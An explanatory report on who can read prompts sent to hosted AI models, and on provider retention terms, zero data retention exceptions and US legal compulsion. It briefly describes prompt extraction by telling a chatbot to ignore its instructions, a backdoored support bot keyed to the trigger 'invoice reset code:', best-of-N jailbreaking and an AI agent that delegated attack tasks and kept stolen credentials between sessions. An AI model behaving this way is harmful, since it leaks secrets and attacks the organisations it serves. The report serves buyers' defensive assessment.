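# Back doors and compulsory data sharing in hosted AI models, and how enterprises can test for them

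## Who can read a prompt sent to a hosted model?

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on another organisation's servers and that customers reach over a network. When an employee enters text, called a prompt, software sends it to the firm that runs the model, and that firm's servers send back an answer. The customer avoids buying and running expensive hardware, but at least one other company, and often several, receives the prompt in readable form.

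Businesses have two separate worries about who can read their prompts, and people tend to call both "back doors". A true back door is a hidden means, built deliberately, of getting data out of a system or changing its behaviour. Compulsory data sharing happens when a contract or a law requires customer data to be retained or disclosed and the customer cannot decline. Knowing which machines the text passes through, and who runs them, helps to tell the two apart.

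### The path of one request

Suppose an employee pastes a supplier contract into the company's AI assistant and asks for the termination clauses. The assistant is an ordinary program that puts the contract and the question into a request, along with the name of a model, the company's standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call and some settings. It sends the request to an endpoint, the network address where a provider offers a particular model.

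In the simplest arrangement, the firm that runs the model also owns the endpoint. Many companies place intermediaries between themselves and that firm. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use them to manage access keys, spread work across models, cut costs and keep a fallback when one provider fails. The supplier contract in this example will pass through two intermediaries.

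The first is the company's own gateway, a checkpoint for all of its AI traffic. Whoever runs the gateway holds the full document. That is the company's IT department if the software runs on the company's machines, and a vendor if the gateway is a cloud service. What the gateway writes down depends heavily on the product. As Cloudflare's *Logging* explains, the AI Gateway of that internet-infrastructure company keeps logs by default, and each log can include the prompt and the response. A newer setting, which Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) announced in March, lets a customer keep the token counts and costs but drop the text; unless someone changes it, the text stays. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and providers bill for it.)

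LiteLLM, a gateway that companies can run themselves, has the opposite default. It records spending but not the text until an administrator turns text storage on. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* explains that switching storage off for one team affects only that one log, and any other logging tool connected to the gateway still receives the content. Kong's log format has fields for the full request and the full response, as its *AI Gateway audit log reference* shows. So the company itself may well have made the first stored copy of the supplier contract, without anyone deciding to. That copy is also the easiest to find, since the company's own administrators can look for it.

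The next party that may read a prompt is the aggregator, a service that takes requests through one interface and passes them to many inference providers, the companies whose machines run the models. OpenRouter, one such aggregator, does not store prompts or answers by default, but it stores metadata such as token counts and response times for every request. It also scans requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through and may keep what it flags. The scan covers even traffic under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing. An aggregator can therefore promise not to store prompts without promising not to read them.

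The aggregator then picks an inference provider. Each provider has its own rules on retention and training, as OpenRouter documents, and customers can exclude providers whose rules they dislike. If a customer excludes none, identical requests can go to different firms with different policies.

At the inference provider, serving software turns the text into numbers and runs the model on them. Whoever administers that software can decide what it records. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, request logging is off by default, and prompt text is logged only if the operator turns logging on and sets it to the most detailed level, according to vLLM's command reference. The customer sees neither setting. Firms that serve their own closed models often keep more by policy. OpenAI, for example, generates abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts and responses. It also tells business customers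 that it encrypts their content in transit to its own service providers, so some content goes to those companies too. A company that handles customer data for a provider in this way is called a subprocessor.

The answer travels back along the same route, and everyone who could read the question can read the answer.

### Why encryption in transit does not hide the text

Every connection on this route normally uses transport layer security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS protects text while it travels between two machines, but not after the receiving machine decrypts it.

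*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intermediary is the endpoint of the customer's TLS session, holds the request in plain text, and opens a second TLS session to the next firm. In normal operation, it can read the prompt, the answer, the output of any tools and any passwords in the traffic for as long as the request lasts. TLS prevents eavesdroppers on the network from reading the traffic, but every firm on the route can read all of it.

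Xie and colleagues built an intermediary that handles readable text only inside a hardware enclave, a region of the processor that the machine's operator cannot look into. The customer's software sends the prompt only after checking the enclave by remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. The operator can see only token counts, message lengths and timings. But the design protects the prompt only at the intermediary, and the inference provider still receives it in full.

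A customer who uses an ordinary intermediary cannot see what happens to a prompt after the intermediary receives it. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays, which resell access to other companies' models, often without those companies' permission. They could compare the relays' answers, tool calls and bills with those of the official services, but they could not test whether a relay kept the conversations, because a relay can store every word and still return a correct answer. When several intermediaries handle one request, a tampered answer may show that something went wrong, but not at which firm.

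### What weights are, and how data gets out

People suspect the model itself more than any other part of this chain, particularly when its developer is in another country. Much of that suspicion comes from misunderstanding what a model is.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. IBM describes AI models as huge arrays of numbers, whereas ordinary software is made of source code. The code that runs the model is separate from the weights, and PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* calls it the "inference" source code. To answer the question about termination clauses, the serving software splits the document into tokens, converts them into numbers, and combines those with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions that produces a score for every token that could come next. The software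 picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

That arithmetic cannot open a network connection, so for the supplier contract to leave the machine, something other than the weights has to send it.

The software that serves a model can read the prompts sent to it. One such program, vLLM, sends usage data to its developers by default, including the processor type, amount of memory, model architecture and software version. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* includes a sample report, which contains no prompts, and lists the settings that turn reporting off. The vLLM source code shows that the program sends a further report every ten minutes while it runs. This data is harmless, but a program that can send it to an outside server could also send prompts, and an operator wouldn't notice either without checking what the program sends.

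The contents of a prompt can also leak through the model's output, which goes to whatever person or program requested it and can include anything in the model's input. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, February 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of a chatbot whose standing instructions contain a secret password and an order never to reveal it. A user may get the password simply by telling the model to ignore its instructions.

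Tools are the widest opening of the three. The model writes a structured request, for instance to search the web or run a command, and the program around it carries out the request and returns the result. A model that has just read the supplier contract could put a paragraph of it into a search query, which would give that paragraph to the search company. Nccdavid advised treating the language model as a potential attacker and giving it access to nothing that an attacker should not reach. That advice was cautious for the chatbots of 2024, but it looks like the minimum for a coding agent that runs shell commands with a developer's own permissions.

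Model weights are only numbers, but the files that carry them can also contain executable code. *Pickle Scanning*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warns that pickle, for years the usual file format for weights, can run arbitrary code on the machine that loads it. The newer safetensors format prevents this because a file holds only a short text header and raw numerical data, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. Some models also come with separate program files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 36,697 repositories with custom code among about 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74 per cent. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model whose repository includes a Python file that runs when a user loads the model with the "trust remote code" option turned on. Such files give attackers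 an opportunity, but they often just describe an unusual model design, so the count is not a measure of malicious code. The model-serving software vLLM leaves the option off by default. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cautions that a safe file format does not guarantee that the program reading it is safe.

All of this code is ordinary software, though, so a security team can read it, block it or run it in isolation, whereas the numbers are much harder to interpret.

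### Four ways the text can reach a third party

A provider's terms may allow it to read customers' prompts. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which customers cannot decline without special approval. OpenRouter makes sharing optional and gives a 1 per cent discount to customers who let it use their prompts and answers to improve its product.

When a statute requires OpenRouter to preserve flagged material, it does so regardless of the customer's settings. A court order for stored prompts also applies largely regardless of those settings, but it can cover only prompts that someone has kept or can be made to keep.

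An outside intruder, a dishonest employee, or the intermediary itself may take a prompt without permission. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, sent planted credentials through 428 paid and free intermediaries. Seventeen touched the researchers' cloud credentials, and nine injected malicious code into their responses.

Finally, an attacker may have trained the model to leak information when a particular input, the trigger, appears, and to behave normally otherwise. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, describes a customer-support chatbot, adjusted by an outside vendor, that works properly until a message contains the phrase "invoice reset code:" and then reveals details of internal procedures. Red Hat labels this a real-world example but names no company or incident, so it is best read as a hypothetical. The chatbot has no outside connection of its own and leaks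 the secret in its answer, so the attacker has to be in a position to receive that answer.

Only some of this counts as a back door. A model with a trained trigger does, because someone built the behaviour on purpose and hid it. So does an intermediary whose operator has secretly programmed it to collect passwords. Data theft through a software bug does not, however bad the result, because nobody put the bug there to let data out. Retention under published terms is not a back door either, because the customer can read about it before signing. Legal compulsion usually isn't one, even when a particular order is secret, because the power itself is public. It would be one if a government made a provider build concealed access into its systems.

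The label matters because it determines where to look. A company worried about retention can read the terms, but it won't find a relay that copies passwords that way, or learn about a court order through testing.

### What the customer can inspect

How much of this a company can check for itself depends on who has the weights and who runs the machines. In the first of three common arrangements, the developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which other firms' software uses to send requests. In the second, the developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", and another firm runs it for customers. In the third, the company downloads the published weights and runs the model on hardware it controls.

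| | Closed model behind an API | Open-weight model hosted by others | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not visible | The published copy, but not the copy the host has loaded | The copy in use |
| Serving software and settings | Not visible | Not visible, though the program's source code may be public | Fully visible |
| Stored prompts | What the provider chooses to show | What the host chooses to show | Fully visible |
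| Outgoing connections | The customer's own side only | The customer's own side only | All of them |
| Outside firms that receive the prompt | The provider, its subprocessors and any intermediaries | The host, its subprocessors and any intermediaries | None, unless software or tools send it out |

People misjudge the middle column, hosted open-weight models. Published weights provide some transparency, because a customer can download them, study them, and compare their answers with the host's. But the host decides which weights it loads. In vLLM, the operator can set the model name that responses carry, so that name is weak evidence of which model produced the answer. A prompt sent to a hosted open-weight model is about as exposed as one sent to a closed model, but a different firm holds the text.

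Who can read a prompt depends largely on who runs the model, so the developer's nationality matters less than many buyers assume. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, points out that a developer that publishes its weights can no longer control or see what users do with them. For example, DeepSeek receives any supplier contract a company sends to DeepSeek's own service, but it receives nothing if the company runs the published weights on its own servers, with the custom code checked and outgoing connections blocked.

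Running a model in-house keeps outsiders from reading prompts, but it does not show what the model has learned to do. The company has all the model's weights and can run any test it likes on them, but the weights that encode a back door's trigger would look like all the others.

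## What do providers' contracts let them keep and share?

A company that cannot inspect the machines running its model has to rely on the provider's written promises. Providers spread the rules for keeping and sharing a prompt across general terms, API terms, privacy policies and technical documentation, and the rules can vary with the model or feature the customer's software calls.

### Training on customers' prompts

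Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, promises in *API and data retention* not to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. The Anthropic terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* also treat customer content as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract.

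On a plain reading, DeepSeek's terms let it use API customers' inputs and outputs to develop and improve its services, after encryption and de-identification. This permission comes from its general terms, updated in March 2026, which count APIs among those services. DeepSeek's API contract, last updated in January 2025, prevails if the two conflict, but it contains nothing about training that would override the general terms. Users can opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but it is unclear whether this affects API traffic. In *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*, cncsmonster treats it as a setting for the website and app, and advises API customers to ask DeepSeek directly.

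De-identification also protects less than it seems to. DeepSeek promises that nobody will be able to trace the text to a specific individual, but that doesn't keep the prices in a supplier contract confidential. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's note for business users, warned early on that DeepSeek's rights to use inputs extend to confidential information.

The strangest term is attributed to MiniMax, a Shanghai developer whose low prices attract people who run AI agents. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw*, by dstreefkerk, quotes a clause from MiniMax's terms of service under which using or disclosing confidential information to improve algorithms or services "does not constitute a breach of confidentiality obligations". Dstreefkerk read this as permission to train, but the clause also covers disclosure. MiniMax could give a customer's document to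 an outside contractor to improve its algorithms or services, and the customer would struggle to call it a breach.

The clause is not in MiniMax's *Terms of Service* as updated on April 15, 2026. That document is a framework, and it refers API customers to separate platform terms, which prevail if the two conflict. MiniMax's *Privacy Policy* also refers API customers to a separate policy and states that it is not a contract. The clause may be in the platform terms, or MiniMax may have dropped it. A buyer should check the platform terms and treat the clause as reported but unconfirmed unless it appears there.

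### Logs for catching misuse

A provider that never trains on prompts may still store them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its service or other people from harm. One of its main interfaces, the Responses API, also stores response data for at least 30 days by default. Developers can turn off this second kind of storage in each request.

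OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to keep content out of its abuse logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes content from the logs, with rare exceptions for images and files, but OpenAI still stores the second copy unless the developer turns that storage off. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes content from the logs and also turns off storage of the second copy, regardless of the settings in the request.

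According to its current documentation, Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default, except on its most capable models. An older Anthropic help article, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, gave 30 days as the standard period for API customers, so a company should check which rule its own agreement follows. The same article gave a period of two years for prompts and answers that Anthropic's safety systems flag as violations, and seven years for the scores those systems assign. Anthropic keeps data tied to user feedback for five years, so an employee who presses the thumbs-down button may create a copy that is kept longer than flagged prompts and answers.

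DeepSeek's API contract sets no retention period. When the company suspects illegal activity, it may keep the relevant records and report them to the authorities. Its data collection is broad, covering prompts, uploaded files and chat history, according to the privacy policy reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

### What zero data retention covers

Under its version of zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on a disk or similar medium, after it has returned the answer. The text can still pass through memory. The promise also does not cover everything derived from the text, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers.

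Providers make fairly similar exceptions to their zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. The largest is for flagged content. Anthropic may keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years despite a ZDR agreement. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspect images for manual review. Providers also make an exception for data they must keep by law, including under a court's preservation order.

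Caches are a smaller exception. When many requests begin with the same long passage, the provider can save the intermediate numbers the model computed from it to avoid repeating the work. OpenAI may keep these numbers for up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory until the cache expires. It also caches the templates customers supply for structured answers, for up to 24 hours after their last use, so a template shouldn't contain confidential names or values.

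Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which run in the background, for 29 days, and data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days. Both companies keep uploaded files until someone deletes them or they expire.

This last exception is the easiest to trigger by accident. Anthropic does not block these features for ZDR customers; it treats using one as choosing to exclude that data from the agreement. If a developer adds code execution to an internal tool, no error message appears, and Anthropic starts keeping copies of data from the tool. Anthropic does block ineligible features for customers on its health-data arrangement, so leaving them available to ZDR customers is a design decision. OpenAI's ineligible endpoints may also store data while ZDR is on. A company can catch this by comparing the features its software calls with the provider's eligibility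 table, and checking again when the software changes.

Anthropic also enables zero data retention (ZDR) for one organisation at a time, and a new organisation under the same account does not inherit it. The agreement does not cover the Console, where engineers try out prompts, or the ordinary Claude chat products for teams and enterprises. A company can therefore have ZDR with Anthropic while most of its employees use a product without it.

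A zero data retention (ZDR) promise binds only the firm that makes it. It does not apply to the customer's own gateway or the outside tools that a model calls. OpenAI warns that data the model sends to a third-party tool server is subject to that server's policies. Customers also cannot observe the deletion, though secrets planted in the text can sometimes reveal that a provider kept and used it.

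### Models that come only with retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and refused zero data retention (ZDR) for both. It keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, wherever the models are sold. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, added on November 9. Requests to these models from an organisation with ZDR fail. To use the models, the organisation must turn on retention for a separate workspace, while its other workspaces keep ZDR.

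Earlier zero-retention agreements still apply to older models, so Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* slightly overstated the rule's effect when it described the rule as overriding them. But customers who had assumed their agreements would cover whatever Anthropic released next were wrong.

OpenAI has similarly kept the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. In one version, it stores their content encrypted and allows no human review unless the law requires it. In the other, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

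Anthropic says it retains data because some attacks are invisible in any single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also look like ordinary programming until someone compares many requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI agrees that it needs some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but while the operation Pogorelec cites shows that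 such attacks happen, it doesn't show how many of them 30 days of logs would catch.

Customers mostly objected to who would hold the logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many enterprises understood the security case but could not easily use the models, because adding another firm that stores sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be allowed to see them. Anthropic had already limited that review, but an outsider could still read a bank's or law firm's conversations. Its staff cannot read retained conversations by default, a small group can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

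Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* credits this pushback for the compromise that followed. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta since November 2026, the customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems read a rolling window of that traffic and send the customer's security team alerts that contain no prompts or answers. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the text. Eligible customers may use the Fable models under ordinary ZDR during the transition, but Anthropic can withdraw that option.

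OpenAI built a close equivalent, Private Safety Processing. Its announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also criticizes rivals that force customers to accept retention. One difference is that OpenAI itself receives a signal giving the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer.

Both companies call the result zero data retention, which is accurate in the sense that the provider keeps no copy. But the customer holds a copy that would not exist under the older kind of zero data retention. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) made this distinction when news of Anthropic's plan first came out. An intruder can steal the customer's copy, and a court can demand it. The customer controls access to the copy and gets a record of each time the provider's software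 opens the store, but that record cannot show what the software did with the text afterwards.

| | Training on API prompts | Retention the customer can switch off | Retention the customer cannot switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only if the customer opts in | Stored responses; abuse logs, with approval | Suspected child-abuse images; legally required records; retention on any model for which OpenAI withdraws ZDR |
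| Anthropic | Only with express permission | Standard retention on most models, with a ZDR agreement | 30 days on Covered Models, unless Anthropic agrees otherwise; flagged content; safety scores; legally required records |
| DeepSeek | Allowed after de-identification; the opt-out may not reach the API | None stated | Records of suspected illegal activity, for no stated period |
| MiniMax, according to dstreefkerk | Reportedly allowed | None found | No stated limit found |

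### Buying the same model through a cloud company

Companies often buy Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and which firm is responsible for their data depends on the exact product. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the data processor, the firm that legally handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor in Microsoft Foundry and on a second Google offering, which Anthropic manages. Two employees using "Claude on Google Cloud" may therefore be under different retention terms. In Foundry, a customer with ZDR needs a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. These terms don't apply to Google's or Microsoft's own models, which have separate contracts.

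The documents also conflict in places. To use certain models on Bedrock, a customer must instruct AWS, through a setting, to retain data and share it with the model's developer. But Anthropic now states that data retained from its Covered Models on Bedrock stays within AWS. The setting may permit more sharing than actually happens. A customer with sensitive data should ask AWS to state in writing whether it shares that data with the developer.

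### OpenRouter and the firms behind it

An aggregator can make promises only about its own machines, and OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement*, updated in August 2026, acknowledges this limit. By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts, with exceptions for legal requirements and malicious use. If a customer turns on zero-data-retention (ZDR) routing, OpenRouter sends requests only to providers that it lists as eligible. It bases the list on each provider's published or stated policy and expressly does not guarantee that providers comply.

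Dstreefkerk recommends setting each request to require ZDR, exclude providers that collect data, and disable fallbacks. Disabling fallbacks is meant to keep OpenRouter from silently switching to a provider without ZDR. Under the agreement, OpenRouter should not do that when ZDR-only routing is on, but the only drawback of the extra setting is some loss of reliability. A company can test the configuration by requesting a model that no eligible provider offers, which should return an error. This shows that the filter works, but not what an eligible provider does with the text.

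Under the agreement, customers who subscribe to notices get 30 days' warning of a new subprocessor, but not of a new model provider, even though model providers receive the prompts. OpenRouter accepts liability for its subprocessors' work as if it were its own, unless the wider agreement provides otherwise. It also refuses to guarantee providers' compliance, and a buyer would need a lawyer to work out how the two terms fit together. Customers agree not to send health, financial or employment information, or passwords, unless OpenRouter has accepted it in advance, so a personnel department that pastes in a sick note could breach the agreement.

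A provider may pass responsibility for customer data to the suppliers of the models it hosts. GMI Cloud, a hosting company, warns in its contract that some models on its service may store inputs or train on them, and refers customers to each model's own terms.

### Subprocessors and the place of storage

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had exported data from Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics for the site where API customers manage their accounts. The data included customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

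The damage stayed limited because Mixpanel had never received the prompts. But an attacker could still use a list of people who manage their employers' OpenAI accounts to write convincing fake messages from OpenAI. ZDR would not have kept any names off that list, because it covers only prompts and answers. Other subprocessors have more access to the text. For example, OpenAI uses Cloudflare to decrypt incoming traffic within the region for its American and European regional addresses. A customer reviewing a provider's list of subprocessors should therefore ask what each one receives, which matters more than how many there are.

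Location promises are similarly limited. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose among ten regions for storage, but it offers to run the model in the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for some models, the United Arab Emirates. A British customer can therefore store its content in Britain, but OpenAI may process its prompts elsewhere. Outside the United States, customers also need approval for OpenAI's stricter retention controls. OpenRouter's European option keeps prompts and answers within the European Union or European Economic Area, but not account data or security logs. DeepSeek stores personal data in China, according to the summary of its privacy policy in BAA Atlas' *Does DeepSeek train on your data?* Mainland Chinese law governs DeepSeek's API contract.

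### What the paperwork establishes

European privacy law requires a contract called a data processing agreement when one company handles personal data for another. It names the controller, which decides why the data is processed, and the processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. OpenRouter's agreement is fairly typical. It requires OpenRouter to bind its subprocessors to similar duties, report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and tell the customer about government demands where the law allows.

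A customer can enforce these duties after a failure, but they do little to reveal one. The 72 hours start only when OpenRouter learns of a leak. The customer may audit once a year, at its own expense, through an auditor that both sides accept, and OpenRouter can suspend the audit if it considers an instruction unlawful. Most of the duties also apply only to personal data. Source code or a price list with no names in it depends on the confidentiality clause in the main contract for protection, which is why the wording reported from MiniMax matters so much.

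In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type I report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Dstreefkerk found Type II audits for OpenAI and Anthropic, but no public report or data processing agreement for MiniMax.

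A SOC 2 Type II report is decent evidence that a provider restricts staff access, reviews its logs and removes departing employees' accounts. But the auditor tests samples and does not follow one customer's prompt to its deletion or look for triggers in a model's weights. A provider that trains on prompts with its customers' consent can pass, because the auditor measures a company against its own commitments. Security is the only mandatory category, so the report may not cover confidentiality or privacy. It may also leave out the controls of the cloud companies and other suppliers that the provider depends on. The buyer should ask for the full report and check which categories, products and dates it covers, which suppliers it omits and which controls failed. OpenRouter's agreement, for instance, lists a "SOC 2 Type II control framework" among its security measures, but a company can adopt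 a framework before any auditor has tested it.

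## When can a court or government compel disclosure?

Almost every retention promise has an exception for records that the law requires the provider to keep or hand over. How much the exception matters depends on who has legal power over the provider, what they can demand, and whether the provider may tell its customer.

The simplest order covers text that a company has already stored. Other orders require a company to stop deleting data, or to capture traffic as it arrives. A few governments can make a company build the means of access before anyone has asked for a particular person's data. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a good defence against a demand for stored text, because the provider has none to hand over. It is weaker against the other demands, because the provider still handles every prompt in memory and a court could order it to start saving some.

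An order goes to whichever company holds the text or can retrieve it, which may be the gateway vendor, the aggregator, the inference provider or a cloud company whose servers they use. The authorities can also go to the customer, who then at least knows about the order.

### American warrants and data held abroad

The main American law on stored text is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Investigators can use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge, to get basic account details such as a name, a payment method and login times. They need a court order based on specific facts to get most other account records. They generally get a search warrant for content, and a judge must find probable cause of a crime to issue one. The statute still allows weaker orders for some content, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant for email, and large providers have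 insisted on warrants since.

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computing in mind. An AI service that processes text for the public fits the rented computing category fairly well, though courts have rarely had to decide this. Investigators already treat it that way. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Agents in the child-exploitation case already knew some of the suspect's prompts and wanted OpenAI to identify who wrote them.

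The government does not have to tell the customer about a warrant served on a provider. Many providers promise to notify customers themselves, but a judge can forbid this if notice might endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. Businesses get slightly better treatment than individuals, because Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to ask a company directly for its cloud data where that is practical and would not harm the investigation. Investigators can also send a letter, without a judge's approval, requiring a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90.

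Storing data in another country does not put it out of reach. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, and an appeals court took its side. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is. Because the Act covers data that a provider controls, a warrant served on an American parent company can reach files on a German subsidiary's servers if the parent can retrieve them. Foreign companies that do enough business in the United States can come under the same rule.

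The CLOUD Act gave providers one new way to object to a demand for data, and it did not lower the standard for getting a warrant. A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia were the first to sign one. For customers elsewhere, the provider has to rely on comity, the older principle that judges should weigh a foreign country's interests before ordering someone to break its laws, though they may still order disclosure.

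### Section 702 after its repeal

Warrants serve criminal cases, but for foreign intelligence the United States has relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that a special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, so the agencies do not need an order for each target. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That figure does not show which services the targets used, so it cannot show whether the agencies collected AI prompts.

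Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, as do the directives that tell individual companies to help. A company can challenge a directive before the FISA court, but the court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, the court ruled that old directives still bound the companies that had received them. According to the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group that wants tighter limits on the programme, the court approved the current certifications on March 17, 2026, so collection can run until March 2027.

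If Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect an ordinary foreign business much better than Section 702 did. But Congress may well act first. In November the heads of the intelligence community, the CIA and the Justice Department asked it to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to do so.

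The best-known reform proposal would make agencies get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, which would not protect foreign customers. A proposal to narrow the list of companies that the government can compel would matter more to them. Congress widened that list in 2024, and Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, testified in January 2026 that it now covers a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Companies that store or process customers' data for the public were already on the list before 2024, so a large AI provider probably gains little from arguing about the 2024 additions.

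### How a lawsuit overrode deletion at OpenAI

The best-documented case of compelled retention at an AI company began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of news articles. Other publishers brought similar claims. In American civil cases, each side must preserve relevant records and hand them over on request, a process called discovery. The publishers argued that users' conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and that OpenAI was deleting this evidence.

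In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A few days later the court refused to reconsider (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). On June 26 District Judge Sidney Stein also declined to lift the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used them to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

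OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API logs within 30 days. Under the order, it moved the data into a separate store that a small legal and security team could open. Chats that users deleted disappeared from their view, but OpenAI kept a copy.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the customers affected by the order: users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. Team was a product for businesses, so paying for a business plan did not in itself exempt a company. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were API customers using ZDR endpoints.

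ZDR endpoints and Enterprise chats were exempt from the order for different reasons. OpenAI stored nothing from ZDR endpoints, so it had nothing to preserve. It did store Enterprise chats, for as long as each customer's administrators chose, but the magistrate judge made clear at a hearing on May 27 that the order excluded them, and a different judge might not have done so.

ZDR does not guarantee protection from every civil order. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to preserve visitor data that its servers held only briefly in memory. The judge in the OpenAI case did not go that far, but a court seeking prompts from a ZDR service could cite the TorrentSpy order as a precedent.

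OpenAI and the publishers negotiated an end to the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion of new data from September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts tied to about 90 website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains appear to be small news sites, with a few larger ones such as the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald.

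OpenAI preserved deleted chats from Europe, along with everyone else's, for more than four months before European data was exempted, while saying that the demand did not fit its privacy standards. The exemption depended on where the user was when making the request, not on where OpenAI stored the answer.

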